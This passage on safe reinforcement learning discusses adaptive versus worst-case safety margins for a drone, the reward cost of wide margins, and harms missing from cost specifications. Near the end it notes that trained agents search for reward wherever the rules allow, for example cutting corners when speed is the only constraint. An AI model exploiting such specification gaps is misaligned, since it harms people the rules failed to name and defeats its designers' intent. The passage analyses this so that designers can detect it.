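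Updating the model in flight can also make a safeguard less restrictive. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small drone through a gradually narrowing artificial canyon whose walls reflected the air from its rotors. One version of the safeguard always assumed the worst disturbance. The other predicted the next disturbances from recent motion and allowed for three standard deviations on each side. Over five flights with each version, the first accepted 25% of the policy's actions in the narrow section and the second accepted 63%. The second version therefore let the learning policy gather much more experience from its own actions there.

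The researchers report no loss of safety, but the prediction is not a strict bound. If the errors followed a bell curve and the prediction were perfect, about one measurement in 370 would still fall outside three standard deviations. At the drone's 50 steps per second, that is roughly once every seven seconds for each component of the disturbance. One such error need not cause a crash. Nothing in the recent motion predicts an abrupt push by a person, however, and Hadjiloizou and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover this case.

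### What a wider margin costs

A wider safety margin protects against errors of every size up to the margin, including errors the designer didn't foresee, and it can do so with little loss of reward. In Fan and colleagues' tests, some Car-Run policies drove more slowly than the ordinary one and earned 7% to 15% less reward, but had no violations under attack up to $\epsilon = 0.10$. At 0.20 their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. These policies also came from a different training algorithm, so the lower speed may not explain the whole difference.

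The loss was much larger on Car-Circle, where training against attacks reduced the return by 39%. In the canyon, the worst-case margin more than halved the share of accepted actions. The difference depends partly on whether good performance requires operating close to the safety limit.

Safety margins restrict the agent less if they are wide only where the uncertainty is large. Rober and colleagues tested this with a sensor that was much less reliable near one end of the safe range than near the other. A barrier filter with a fixed error allowance kept the agent equally far from both ends, while GUARDIAN kept it back only at the unreliable end. Varying the margin this way requires a reliable estimate of the uncertainty in each place, and a designer without one may have to use the wider margin everywhere.

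### Harm that nobody specified

A safety margin does not protect against a harm that is missing from the specification. A filter proven to keep a robot away from a drop will still let it run into a person unless the designer has also defined people as obstacles. Such a collision does not invalidate the proof, which covers only the drop.

Even research benchmarks leave out obvious harms. In the driving task that Fan and colleagues used, the cost counts only steps above 10 kilometres per hour. Leaving the road or hitting something ends the episode but adds no cost, so a car that crashes at low speed on its first step gets a perfect safety score. Ending an episode early can also hide harm that the cost does include. In one of their drone tasks, stronger attacks raised the cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26, but so many flights ended early that the total cost per episode fell at the higher attack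 strengths.

Krasowski and colleagues warn that hand-written rewards can overlook details, and that people find it hard to communicate safety constraints that are rare or apply only under certain conditions. Writing a cost signal or a formal rule involves the same difficulties. Training can make an omission worse, because the agent keeps looking for reward wherever the rules allow it. If a speed limit is the only constraint, for example, the agent may learn to cut corners to finish faster.

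An online check can detect an unexpected gust because the robot's motion no longer matches the prediction. Harm that the safety specification omits causes no such mismatch and isn't counted as a violation. To find it, people have to record outcomes that the safeguard doesn't use, such as crashes, damage, episodes that end early and complaints from bystanders. Fan and colleagues could tell that early endings were hiding violations because they recorded the endings separately from the cost.
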